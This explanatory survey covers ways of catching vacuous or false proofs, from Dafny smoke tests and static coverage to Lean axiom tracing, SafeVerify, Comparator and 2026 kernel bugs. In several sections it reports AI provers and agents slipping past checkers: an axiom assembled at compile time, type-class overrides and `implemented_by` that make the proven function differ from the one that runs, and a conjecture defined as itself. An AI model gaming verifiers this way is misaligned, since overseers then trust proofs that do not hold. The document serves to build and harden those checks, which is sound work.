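A source check can find `assume false` in the program text, but it doesn't help when two reasonable-looking preconditions contradict each other or a library contract guarantees something impossible. If the assumptions alone are contradictory, the proof still succeeds after a checker replaces the goal with `false`. A checker can therefore look for vacuous proofs by changing something that should affect the verdict and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

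### Origins in model checking

In 1997, Beer and colleagues described how to detect properties that hold vacuously in a model, and how to produce an "interesting witness" for the others. For the property that every request is eventually granted, an interesting witness is an execution that contains a request and satisfies the property. Their method covered a limited class of properties, and *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) extended it to CTL*, a more expressive logic for statements about a system's possible executions.

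Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that most algorithms for detecting vacuity change the specification and repeat the check. For example, one could replace the grant in a property with an event that never happens. If the property still holds, grants had nothing to do with the result. Ben-David and Kupferman add that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. The same problem arises with program verifiers.

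### Smoke tests

The simplest version for programs is the smoke test. It inserts `assert false` at some point in the program and runs the verifier. The rule for assertions gives

wp(assert false, Q) = false ∧ Q = false,

so the verifier has to prove that no execution reaches this point. In `Between`, the method with the contradictory preconditions, a smoke test at the start of the body produces the obligation

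(lo < hi ∧ hi < lo + 1) ⟹ false.

Dafny proves the assertion because the premise is never true, and this exposes the mistake. With the intended precondition, `hi > lo + 1`, the values lo = 0 and hi = 2 would be a counterexample, and Dafny would report an error, which is the desired result in a smoke test.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) lists Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C among the tools that can insert these assertions automatically. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a similar check in a verifier for smart contracts, using the example of a rule that requires both x > 2 and x < 1. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a variant for Lean that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, about which nothing is known, and checks whether the existing proof still compiles. Because this variant reuses the existing proof instead of searching for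 a new one, it detects a contradiction only if that proof relied on the contradiction.

Frama-C's smoke tests also find contradictions in contracts for external code. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, give the example of a C function that adds 1 to the number at a given address. Its contract correctly states the new value but also wrongly states that the function changes nothing. The old and new values must then be equal and also differ by 1, so the verifier can prove anything after a call to the function. A smoke test just after the call detects the contradiction.

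Testing every line is unnecessary, because in a run of plain assignments, either all the lines are reachable or none are. Frama-C therefore puts its tests at the start of functions and loops, after calls, and in each branch of an `if`. It also uses `check`, which tests a condition without assuming it afterwards. Dafny, however, assumes an assertion for the rest of the method even if it fails, so when someone inserts `assert false` by hand, a second one further down will always verify.

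Smoke tests are slow because they are invalid in a sound program, and on large projects the solver usually keeps trying to prove them until it runs out of time. It often proves valid obligations quickly. Thales, an electronics company, used smoke tests while verifying a smart-card virtual machine with over 7,000 lines of C and 30,000 lines of annotations. The 2,350 tests added about 20 minutes (8%) to a proof that took over four hours. In 37 of them the verifier proved `false`, each time at a point that the project's assumptions had deliberately made unreachable. Blanchard and colleagues also found real contradictions in the axioms of Frama-C's own library.

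Even if the verifier fails to prove `false`, the assumptions may still contradict each other. If the solver returns "satisfiable", a consistent state exists, but if it returns "unknown" or times out, the assumptions could be either consistent or contradictory. In the smart-card project, six of the 37 results depended on the SMT solver. It found only one of them with a limit of one second per test, but all six with a limit of two seconds. Raising the limit to ten seconds revealed no more, which suggests but does not prove that there are none.

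A smoke test can also miss an assumption that excludes only some executions. If `UpperBound` contains `assume a <= 0`, the verifier ignores every positive `a`, but every point in the method is still reachable with other values, so no smoke test succeeds.

### Static coverage

A smoke test needs an extra query for each point it checks, whereas static coverage gets similar information from the original proof. When a solver finds its input unsatisfiable, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the input formulas that contradict each other. The input includes the negated goal. If the core omits the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other on their own, and the proof is vacuous.

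To connect the core with the program, Tomb and Joshi give each assertion and assumption a label L and a Boolean variable v_L, and add the variable to the usual rules:

- wp(assert_L P, Q) = (v_L ∧ P) ∧ Q
- wp(assume_L P, Q) = (v_L ⟹ P) ⟹ Q

The solver receives the negated proof obligation and, for each v_L, a separate statement that v_L is true. When every v_L is true, the rules are the same as before. If the core omits an assumption's variable, the proof would also work with v_L false. The rule then becomes true ⟹ Q, so the assumption was unnecessary. If the core omits an assertion's variable, the proof still works when v_L is false and the assertion becomes `assert false`, which is what a smoke test would find with an extra query.

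The code below follows Tomb and Joshi's main example. `Find` has a contract but no body, as it might in a half-finished program.

```dafny
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, key: int, lo: int, hi: int): (pos: int)
  requires 0 <= lo < |s|
  requires 0 <= hi < |s|
  ensures lo < pos < hi
  ensures s[pos] == key

method CallFind() {
  var s := [42, 43];
  var pos := Find(s, 47, 0, 1);
  assert s[pos] == 45;
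}
```

The call satisfies both preconditions, since 0 and 1 are valid positions in a sequence of length 2. After the call, Dafny assumes that 0 < pos < 1, which no integer satisfies. It can therefore prove that `s[pos]` is 45, although the sequence contains only 42 and 43. The two bounds on `pos` form an unsatisfiable core that doesn't include the asserted equation.

By default, Dafny reports "2 verified, 0 errors" with no warning. With static coverage turned on, it also warns that it used contradictory assumptions, once for the assertion and once for the automatic check that `pos` is in range. A smoke test of `Find`'s preconditions would have found nothing, because they are consistent and the contradiction arises only for adjacent indices.

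Changing the first postcondition to `lo <= pos <= hi` alone would not repair the contract, because the second requires `s[pos]` to be 47 and the sequence has no 47. A search function needs a way to report failure, such as returning the array length, as `Search` does.

What an uncovered element means depends on its role:

- An uncovered goal has a vacuous proof.
- An uncovered assumption is unnecessary.
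- An uncovered statement in the code is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification.

Tomb and Joshi illustrate the last two with a binary search that requires a sorted array but has no postcondition. Dafny only has to prove that the indices stay in range, which doesn't depend on the order of the elements, so the precondition is uncovered. The `return` statements are also uncovered because they could return any other integer without affecting the proof. The programmer may have wanted to prove only that the search doesn't crash, but the lack of coverage can also reveal a forgotten postcondition.

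### How well coverage works on real code

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on two Amazon Web Services cryptography libraries, a private project and Dafny's standard library, which together have about 22,800 proof goals. It produced 707 warnings, and their breakdown by cause accounts for 705 of them:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or `assume` | 270 |
| Assertion that no later proof needs | 267 |
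| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
| Explicit `assume false` | 17 |
| Run-time test of a fact already proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

The most serious finding was the contradiction in the background axioms about newly created objects, which affected one of the libraries. No source check on the library would have found it, because the library's programmers had not written the faulty axioms. Dafny's developers have since fixed the contradiction. The proofs by contradiction are harmless, and a programmer can silence those warnings by adding the attribute `{:contradiction}` to the assertion.

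On the private project, coverage gave 78 warnings and Boogie's smoke tests gave 2,897, too many for anyone to review. The smoke tests also took about 3.5 times as much solver work. Smoke testing failed on many of the other benchmarks, so this comparison covers only one project.

Static coverage increased the average time per query by 20% to 73%, depending on the project. Most of the increase came from a few very hard queries, and the median change was between −4% and 6%. Static coverage also makes some working proofs fail, which is a bigger drawback. When Tomb and Joshi repeated verification five times with small random variations, coverage raised the number of failures from 18 to 85 on the private project and from 13 to 42 on the standard library.

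Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option warns about goals that the solver didn't need, and `--warn-redundant-assumptions` warns about assumptions that it didn't need. The announcement by Dafny (2023) recommends using both routinely. The programmer has to look in the verification log for reports of unconstrained code.

The analysis can miss a contradiction because solvers don't guarantee that a core is as small as possible. If the core happens to include the goal along with contradictory assumptions, Dafny gives no warning. Coverage can also list an assertion as unnecessary even though the proof fails without it. This happens when the proof doesn't use the assertion as a premise, but the assertion contains a term that causes the solver to apply a general fact.

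*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a tool that reduces the first problem by removing elements from the core one at a time and testing whether the rest is still unsatisfiable. The paper compares the tool's results with human ratings of 252 small Dafny programs. The tool rated all 184 strong postconditions as strong, but it also rated 21 of the 34 weak ones as strong. This can happen because coverage only measures whether the proof uses a line, and the proof of a weak postcondition can use every line. For example, the postcondition of the `Max` method that returns 0 only requires a non-negative result, but the proof needs the assignment `r := 0`, so every line is covered.

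### Changing the program under a fixed specification

Mutation testing is a more direct way to look for weak specifications. A tool makes a small change to the program and verifies the changed version, called a mutant, against the original specification. If the mutant passes, the specification may be too weak.

*MutDafny* gives the example of a method that should return the elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the method to return all such elements. After the `if` block that collects them is deleted, the method always returns an empty list but still verifies. The tool has 40 kinds of mutation. In a trial on 794 programs, a manual review of 284 mutants that still verified uncovered five weak specifications.

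Many surviving mutants are harmless because they behave the same as the original. In `Search`, for example, replacing `pos < a.Length` with `pos != a.Length` doesn't change the behavior, since `pos` never exceeds the length. An earlier tool, IronSpec, mutates the specification instead. If a method still verifies against a stronger specification, the code satisfies more than the original specification required.

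Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, avoid the manual review by producing evidence that Dafny can recheck. They start from an exact definition. Let Q(x, y) be the postcondition for input x and output y, and let

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

be the set of outputs that it permits. A specification is strong if at least one input satisfies the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. It is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such input. The definition assumes a deterministic method, which always returns the same output for the same input.

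To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert calls the method twice with the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. For `Search`, a simplified version of this test would be:

```dafny
method SearchTwice(a: array<int>, start: int, key: int)
  returns (p: int, q: int)
  requires 0 <= start <= a.Length
  ensures p == q
{
  p := Search(a, start, key);
  q := Search(a, start, key);
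}
```

Dafny uses only the contract of `Search` here, so a successful proof shows that the contract determines the result. If p were smaller than q, then p would be less than the array's length, and by the contract `a[p]` would equal `key`. But the contract guarantees that no position from `start` up to q − 1 holds `key` for the second call, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out q < p.

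If this proof fails, the specification may be weak, or Dafny may just need a hint. To find evidence of weakness, DafnyCert looks for a second program that satisfies the same contract and an input on which the two programs return different results. For the version of `Search` without its last postcondition, the body `pos := a.Length;` is such a program. On the array [7] with `start` 0 and `key` 7, the original returns 0 and the new body returns 1.

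DafnyCert gets its candidate programs from MutDafny, with nine additional mutations, one of which replaces the whole body with default values. It then generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, runs the original and the mutant on them, and compares the outputs. A mutant that returns a different result cannot be equivalent to the original, so this check rules out harmless mutants.

A separate validator checks the evidence, regardless of who produced it. It confirms that the original method and contract are unchanged, rejects unproved assumptions in the added code, and reruns Dafny. For a claim of strength, it adds a smoke test, because a contradictory precondition would make the two results vacuously equal. A smoke test can miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues still have to assume that the precondition is satisfiable.

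They applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and obtained evidence automatically for 3,570 (91.3%). They settled four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the other 336 to an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which completed them for about $90. The validator checked the agent's work too, so nobody had to trust the agent. Overall, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

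These results contradicted the benchmarks' labels for 638 methods (16.3%). In one benchmark, a language model had written the specifications, and each label recorded whether it had been asked for a strong or a weak one. Among the files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. One method should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition only requires a non-negative answer. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the contract. Human labels in the other benchmark were more accurate, with 19 such errors among 218 methods.

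A strong specification can still be wrong. If the postcondition of `Max` were `r == 0`, it would permit exactly one result for every input, and that result would usually be wrong. A weak specification may also be what the user wants. For example, `UpperBound` can return any number that is at least as large as both arguments.

### Running the postcondition

Another way to test a specification is to run its postcondition on right and wrong outputs. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built Post2Exe for their benchmark of 1,006 programming problems. Post2Exe translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust program, which takes an input and an output and checks whether the postcondition holds. Vempaty and colleagues point out that running such a program on a wrong output exposes a weak predicate like `MaxCorrect`.

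The correct outputs come from verified programs that the competition websites had also accepted. Xie and colleagues got the wrong outputs by running faulty variants of these programs, some written by a language model and others produced by a mutation tool, and by altering correct outputs directly. The median problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,610 wrong ones.

Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but Post2Exe found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but, by the same test, a correct specification for only 57.2%.

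Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. Others contain statements about infinitely many values, which no program can check one by one, so people had to review those. The test also needs reliable examples. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) notes that the benchmark's repository has 61 extra problems without test suites, because judging their outputs requires a separate program for each problem.

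### When the assumption is the goal

None of these methods reliably detects an `assume` statement that assumes exactly what the verifier should prove. Suppose the body of `UpperBound` is `r := 0;` followed by `assume r >= a && r >= b;`. A smoke test at the end of the body can't derive `false` from r = 0, r ≥ a and r ≥ b, because all three conditions hold when a and b are 0.

Static coverage doesn't warn about a contradiction either. The assumption conflicts with the negated goal, so the core includes both. Dafny therefore classifies the goal as properly proved and the assumption as necessary. The only remaining clue is that a minimal core leaves `r := 0` uncovered, because the proof doesn't need that assignment. Even this clue disappears if another proof needs the same line, for example to show that an array index is in range.

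A smoke test catches an assumed goal only if the code violates the goal on every execution that reaches the assumption, as the body `r := a - 1` does. DafnyCert's two-call test and Post2Exe don't help because they examine the contract, and the fault is in the body. Finding the fault requires a source check like the one in DafnyCert's validator.

| Fault | Smoke test | Static coverage | DafnyCert's strength tests | Post2Exe |
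|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assume false` in the body | Yes, if placed after it | Yes, later goals are uncovered | No | No |
| Assuming the goal | Only if the code is wrong on every execution that reaches it | Same, but may show unused code | No | No |
| Missing or always-true postcondition | No | Often, through unused code | Yes, if it finds a differing program and input | Yes, with wrong outputs to test |
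| Postcondition that also permits wrong results | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it finds a differing program and input | Yes, if a test includes such a result |
| Postcondition that demands one wrong result | No | No | No, it counts as strong | Yes, if a test has the right result |

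## Tracing axioms and rechecking proofs in Lean and Rocq

A finished proof in Lean or Rocq records the theorem, definition or axiom that justifies each step. A program can follow these references back to the axioms, and a separate kernel can recheck the whole proof. In Dafny, the solver's verdict doesn't record assumed goals, so a checker has to search the source code for them.

### How `sorry` becomes an axiom

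Lean programmers write `sorry` where a proof is missing. In the example below, the first theorem has no proof, and the second relies on the first.

```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  sorry

theorem le_squares (n : Nat) : n + n ≤ n * n + n * n :=
  Nat.add_le_add (le_square n) (le_square n)

#print axioms le_squares
```

Lean warns about `le_square` but not about `le_squares`. The editor even puts blue double check marks next to `le_squares` to show that the kernel has accepted its proof. But the last line lists `sorryAx` among the axioms that `le_squares` depends on, so the proof is incomplete. Lean translates every `sorry` into a use of this axiom, which supplies a proof of any statement, true or false.

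`sorry` is therefore logically as strong as `assume false`, but easier to trace. The `dafny audit` command doesn't show which proofs rely on an assumption, and an unsatisfiable core covers only one solver query. Lean's axiom list includes every axiom a theorem depends on, whether directly or through lemmas.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that a finished proof may use:

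- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, the type that results from treating them as one.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. The law that every statement is either true or false follows from it, with the help of the other two.

If any other axiom appears, the theorem holds only if that axiom is sound.

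Axiom tracing also finds declarations that a source search would miss. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from FormalQualBench, a benchmark on which AI agents write Lean proofs. One submission assembled an axiom declaration during compilation, so the keyword `axiom` never appeared in the source. The file compiled, but its proof still had to refer to the new axiom, so a trace would list it.

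### Native evaluation and the compiler

Lean can prove some statements by calculation. The `decide` tactic normally has the kernel carry out the calculation, which is slow. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation.

Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every annotation that makes the compiler run different code from the definition. For example, the attribute `implemented_by` lets a programmer attach a faster version of a function without proving that the two versions agree. If they differ on some input, native evaluation can prove a false statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that compiler bugs and such replacements have produced proofs of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction.

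*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that asks AI agents to write and verify whole Lean repositories. Its grader accepts only the three standard axioms unless a repository's curator has approved others. It rejected 368 specification outcomes for their axioms, mostly because of `native_decide`. In a typical case, GPT-5.5 had to prove that encoding any number from 0 to 57 as a character and decoding it again returns the same number. The statement is true, and `native_decide` is a legitimate part of Lean. The rejection means only that no kernel had checked the proof. In that run, 28 of the repository's 53 specifications failed for this reason.

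Before version 4.29.0, Lean's native tactics used a few fixed axioms, such as `Lean.ofReduceBool`. They now create a separate axiom for each calculation, with `_native` in its name. A checker that rejects only the old names would accept the new ones, while one that allows only the three standard axioms needs no update.

### `Admitted` and `Print Assumptions` in Rocq

In Rocq, the command `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and turns its statement into an axiom. `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, as `#print axioms` does in Lean.

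Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, used both a source check and an axiom trace. They had Claude Fable 5 design Rocq tools for AI agents, one feature at a time, and keep the features that helped smaller models prove more theorems. Claude could have kept a useless feature if an invalid proof had counted as a success, so the test program checked that the agent had left the imports and the theorem statement unchanged. It also rejected `Admitted`, new axioms and other forms of unfinished proof. The program then recompiled the file alone in a clean directory and compared the output of `Print Assumptions` with a list of axioms from the standard library.

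The program also banned new imports, because an imported file can redefine names that the theorem uses. But some of Rocq's arithmetic tactics need an extra import, so the program could reject valid proofs that used them. Viennot and colleagues' system solved this by loading those tactics in advance. On 244 competition problems with two attempts each, the change produced 99 new successes and 5 new failures.

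### From compilation to a sandboxed check

An axiom list is reliable only if the submission hasn't interfered with Lean itself. Tactics are programs, and a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Several checks are available, and each removes some of the trust that the previous one requires:

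| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The kernel accepted a proof of the theorem as written in the file | The lemmas behind the theorem, the meaning of its notation, and any code that ran during compilation |
| `#print axioms` | No missing proofs or extra axioms behind the theorem | That every declaration went through the kernel, and that the command is working normally |
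| lean4checker | The kernel checks the stored declarations again | The format of the stored files, the kernel, and the meaning of the statement |
| SafeVerify | The statement and its definitions match a trusted file | The compilation of the submission, the imports, and the kernel |
| Comparator | The submission compiles in a sandbox, and the final check runs outside it | The sandbox, Comparator itself, the kernels, and the trusted statement |

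lean4checker deals with declarations that never reached the kernel. Lean keeps everything declared so far in a table, the environment, and low-level code can add entries to it without a check. lean4checker reads the compiled file and sends its declarations through the kernel again, so an unchecked entry with an invalid proof fails. This is kernel replay.

Replay does not show that the file contains the right theorem. An incident in 2025 made this gap widely known. At least three of the successes claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, were not proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F and two were for problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the cause was `apply?`, an ordinary tactic that searches the library for a suitable theorem and can leave a hidden `sorry` behind. Lean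 normally warns about this, but in versions before 4.20.0, an error involving universe levels, which Lean uses to rank types, could suppress the warning. Lean then reported success without having produced a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, disagreed with the many commentators who said that lean4checker would have caught the error. lean4checker doesn't check that the expected theorem exists, so if the theorem is missing, replay can still succeed on the rest of the file. Rute also gave an example that needs no bug, in which a file redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves a theorem that reads `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof is valid, uses no suspicious axiom, and passes both compilation and replay. Rute called for an official tool that compares a submission with a trusted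 statement.

SafeVerify, an unofficial tool that already existed, makes this comparison. It takes two compiled files, a target with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs and a submission that should fill them in. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page in Lean's package index, the tool first replays both files through the kernel. It then checks that the submission contains every declaration in the target, with the same name, kind and type, and uses only the three standard axioms. If a theorem is missing, the submission fails immediately.

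This check also compares specifications, but it does so after Lean has expanded the notation and resolved the names, so a redefined `+` no longer looks like ordinary addition. SafeVerify also requires complete definitions to stay the same, while definitions that depend on `sorry` may change. If a finished function in the target file calls an unfinished one, it also depends on `sorry`, so the submission may replace the bodies of both.

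Comparator, developed by the organization behind Lean, also protects the checking process from the submission. Reservoir's *Comparator* lists its steps:

1. Compile the trusted file, called the challenge, in a sandbox that restricts what the process can write to disk.
2. Export the result to a simpler format.
3. Compile and export the submission in the same way.
4. Check that everything used in the theorem's statement is identical in both files.
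5. Check the axioms in the submission's proof.
6. Replay the submission through the kernel.

The export matters because Lean loads compiled files directly into memory, where a deliberately malformed file could be used to attack the checker. Comparator can also run other kernels. For possibly malicious proofs, the Lean Language Reference recommends the option `--paranoid`, which uses several of them.

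Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but write that it does not address the `apply?` bug, because that bug lay below the level of tactics. But Comparator requires a submission to contain the named theorem with a proof that replays through the kernel. A file missing the theorem should therefore fail, whatever caused the omission.

Even Comparator's check is not sufficient when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture C is true. The solver must define a proposition P and prove that C and P are equivalent, and is expected to set P to "true" or "false". A submission can instead define P as C itself and prove that C is equivalent to C. Comparator accepts this because the name, type and axioms are all correct. According to Reservoir's page, a person or another program must therefore always check how a submission filled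 in such a definition.

### Acceptance rules for open conjectures

Researchers now use these checks to decide whether an AI system has solved an open mathematical problem. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and a proof counted only if SafeVerify accepted it.

The models had full access to a command line, so they could have altered their copy of Lean. Adamczewski split each attempt across three containers without network access. The model worked in the first, and only its Lean source left that container. The second compiled the source with a clean copy of Lean, and the third ran SafeVerify on the compiled file. This closes the gap in SafeVerify, which doesn't protect against code that runs during compilation.

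Adamczewski then rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. This lowered the total to 144, or from 30% to 29% of the conjectures. Neither tool had accepted many false proofs that the other caught. The comparison is less informative about faults that both tools would miss, such as a conjecture whose Lean version differs from the original. Adamczewski used the existing translations without further review and expects some to be wrong.

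*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Comparator from the start. Its benchmark has 68 conjectures based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all open as of August 2026. A submission must prove the exact trusted statement or its negation, use only the three standard axioms, and pass a full replay. The model again works in a separate container and can submit only source code. Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, chose among the existing Lean statements and reviewed the 18 that an AI pipeline had translated. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures with a budget of $300 each, and the other four systems solved none.

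With so few successes, one false proof would change the result considerably, so a slow, strict check makes sense. Other uses need much faster checks.

### Speed against strictness

AXLE, an online service for working with Lean proofs, has handled over 500 million requests. Its checker, `verify_proof`, rejects `sorry`, non-standard axioms, changed statements and declarations marked `unsafe`. It does not replay the environment, so it assumes that every declaration went through the kernel normally. Xin and colleagues chose this design because people use AXLE to train models and run agents that need thousands of answers quickly.

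They compared three checkers on 1,000 real requests, allowing ten minutes for each:

| Checker | Median time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict. AXLE and SafeVerify disagreed on 7 of 999, and in each case SafeVerify rejected a proof of the right theorem. Those proofs contained private helper declarations. Lean includes the file name in the internal names of such declarations, so the target's helpers and the submission's had different names, and SafeVerify reported the target's as missing.

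The agreement with Comparator is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tools rejected the submission in 880 of the 938 cases. Only the 58 acceptances tested whether AXLE lets false proofs through, and Comparator confirmed all of them. Even if the sample was representative, this result is compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 5%. Xin and colleagues also show that someone can deliberately construct an input that AXLE accepts and a replay rejects, and they recommend adding a stricter checker for untrusted code.

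AXLE needs little computation to reject a proof, and only the proofs it accepts need a second check. Running Comparator on the 58 accepted submissions would take about an hour and a half of computing time at its median speed, compared with more than a day for all 1,000. The saving shrinks as the prover improves and more of its proofs pass AXLE.

### Faults that leave no axiom trace

Vero's agents have to write both the program and the proof, which gives them more ways to satisfy a specification without doing the intended work. The grader accepts only what an agent writes in fixed slots, so agents cannot change the specifications. The axiom check runs afterward. Ye and colleagues found that some faults pass both steps.

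One kind of escape hatch uses type classes, Lean's mechanism for deciding what a symbol such as `≤` means for a given type. An agent could define an ordering in which every comparison is true. The specification's text would stay the same, but any requirement that uses this ordering would become trivial. The agent could also give its ordering a high priority, so that Lean uses it instead of the standard one throughout the repository. This adds no axiom, because a definition only gives a symbol a meaning.

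A more serious fault occurs when the proof is about one function and the compiled program runs another. Ye and colleagues found this in a repository for finding shortest paths in a graph. The submission defined the path cost as whatever number meets the specification's definition of the minimum, without saying how to calculate it, so proving that the cost is minimal was almost automatic. It then used `implemented_by` to make the compiled program run a real shortest-path algorithm instead. That program matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so the algorithm may well have been correct, but the theorem did not apply to it.

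A stricter specification would not help, because the function in the proof is defined by the specification. Comparing statements would not help either, since the task leaves the implementation open. SafeVerify's documentation says that the tool does not check for `implemented_by` and suggests searching the source for it. Vero's grader now rejects the attribute in all implementation files. It checks for suspicious type-class definitions with fixed rules and then a language model, so this part of the verdict depends on the model's judgment.

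Vero also uses the kernel to find faults in its specifications. An agent can submit a proof that no implementation satisfies a given specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. Such a proof is better evidence than a smoke test in which the solver runs out of time, because anyone can recheck the proof. This method doesn't help with a specification that is satisfiable but wrong.

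### Kernel bugs in 2026

All these checks depend on a kernel, and kernels can have bugs too. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five faults that allowed a proof of `False`. Release notes for Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe them:

| Fixed in | Fault | Which checks it affected |
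|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | A soundness bug that needs malicious code in the kernel's own process | Not Comparator |
| 4.32.2, July 28 | Incomplete checks on nested inductive types | Comparator with the official kernel |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | A cache that made equality tests depend on their order | The official kernel; nanoda caught the known exploits |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | A missing check when extracting data from a proof | The official kernel and nanoda |
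| 4.34.0, September 14 | Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Kernels that use Lean's runtime system |

Nanoda is a separate kernel written in Rust. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. It is nested if its definition places it inside another type, such as a list of its own elements.

AI helped find most of these bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three from September, using the company's internal models. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed the bug fixed on July 28. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in the discussion-site post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported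 the bug. The developers released a fix within an hour.

Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit different bugs in two kernels. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one. A second kernel protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to occur at the same point in two programs, but less well against someone who searches for a bug in each. Kernels also vary in how independent they are. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that lean4lean, another kernel, derives directly from the official one and probably shares some of its bugs. The arena is a public test suite for kernels, and its maintainers are particularly interested in proofs that a correct kernel should reject.

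A false proof can also get past Lean without a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" with blue check marks beside it. The proof relies on a bug in a low-level function for cutting strings, which the security company's researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affected stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

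According to the release notes, only deliberately constructed proofs would trigger the three bugs from September. That is less reassuring for AI-generated proofs, because DeepSeek's model found the `apply?` bug without anyone asking for an exploit, and triggering that bug required only a common tactic. Proof assistants do have the advantage that once a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel to see which ones fail.

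### Why a solver's answer is harder to recheck

Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" after a search in which it may have simplified the formula many times, substituted particular values into general statements, and combined results from its procedures for arithmetic and arrays. Rechecking the answer would require a record of these steps and a program that implements the rules for each kind of step.

A second solver is also less useful than a second kernel, because it has to search for a proof again, while a kernel only checks one that already exists. The second solver may time out on a formula that the first one proved, which would not show that either is wrong.

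Some solvers can record their steps. This works best for SAT problems, whose formulas contain only true-or-false variables. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic translates statements about fixed-width integers into such formulas and passes them to an external solver. The solver returns a proof, which a verified Lean program checks. If the solver makes a mistake, the check fails. However, `bv_decide` runs the checking program by native evaluation to save time, so its results depend on the compiler, and SafeVerify rejects them under its usual rules.

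Proofs from SMT solvers are harder to check because they also need rules for arithmetic, arrays and quantified statements. cvc5 can already produce such proofs for many problems. If Dafny used them, a small checker could replace the solver in its trusted base, but the translation from the program to the formula would still have to be trusted. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* covers part of that translation. On each run, its modified version of Boogie produces a proof that the Boogie program is correct if the final formula is valid, and the proof assistant Isabelle can check that proof.

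In such a proof, the condition of an `assume` statement would appear as a premise, and a tool could trace it through method calls, as `#print axioms` does for lemmas. Lean is approaching the same goal by adding program verification to a proof assistant. Version 4.34.0 includes experimental syntax for `requires`, `ensures` and loop invariants on Lean functions. Lean turns these into proof obligations, which it tries to prove with its own tactics, so the kernel checks the result and a `sorry` in any obligation can be traced as usual.

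## What AI agents have done when a proof would not go through

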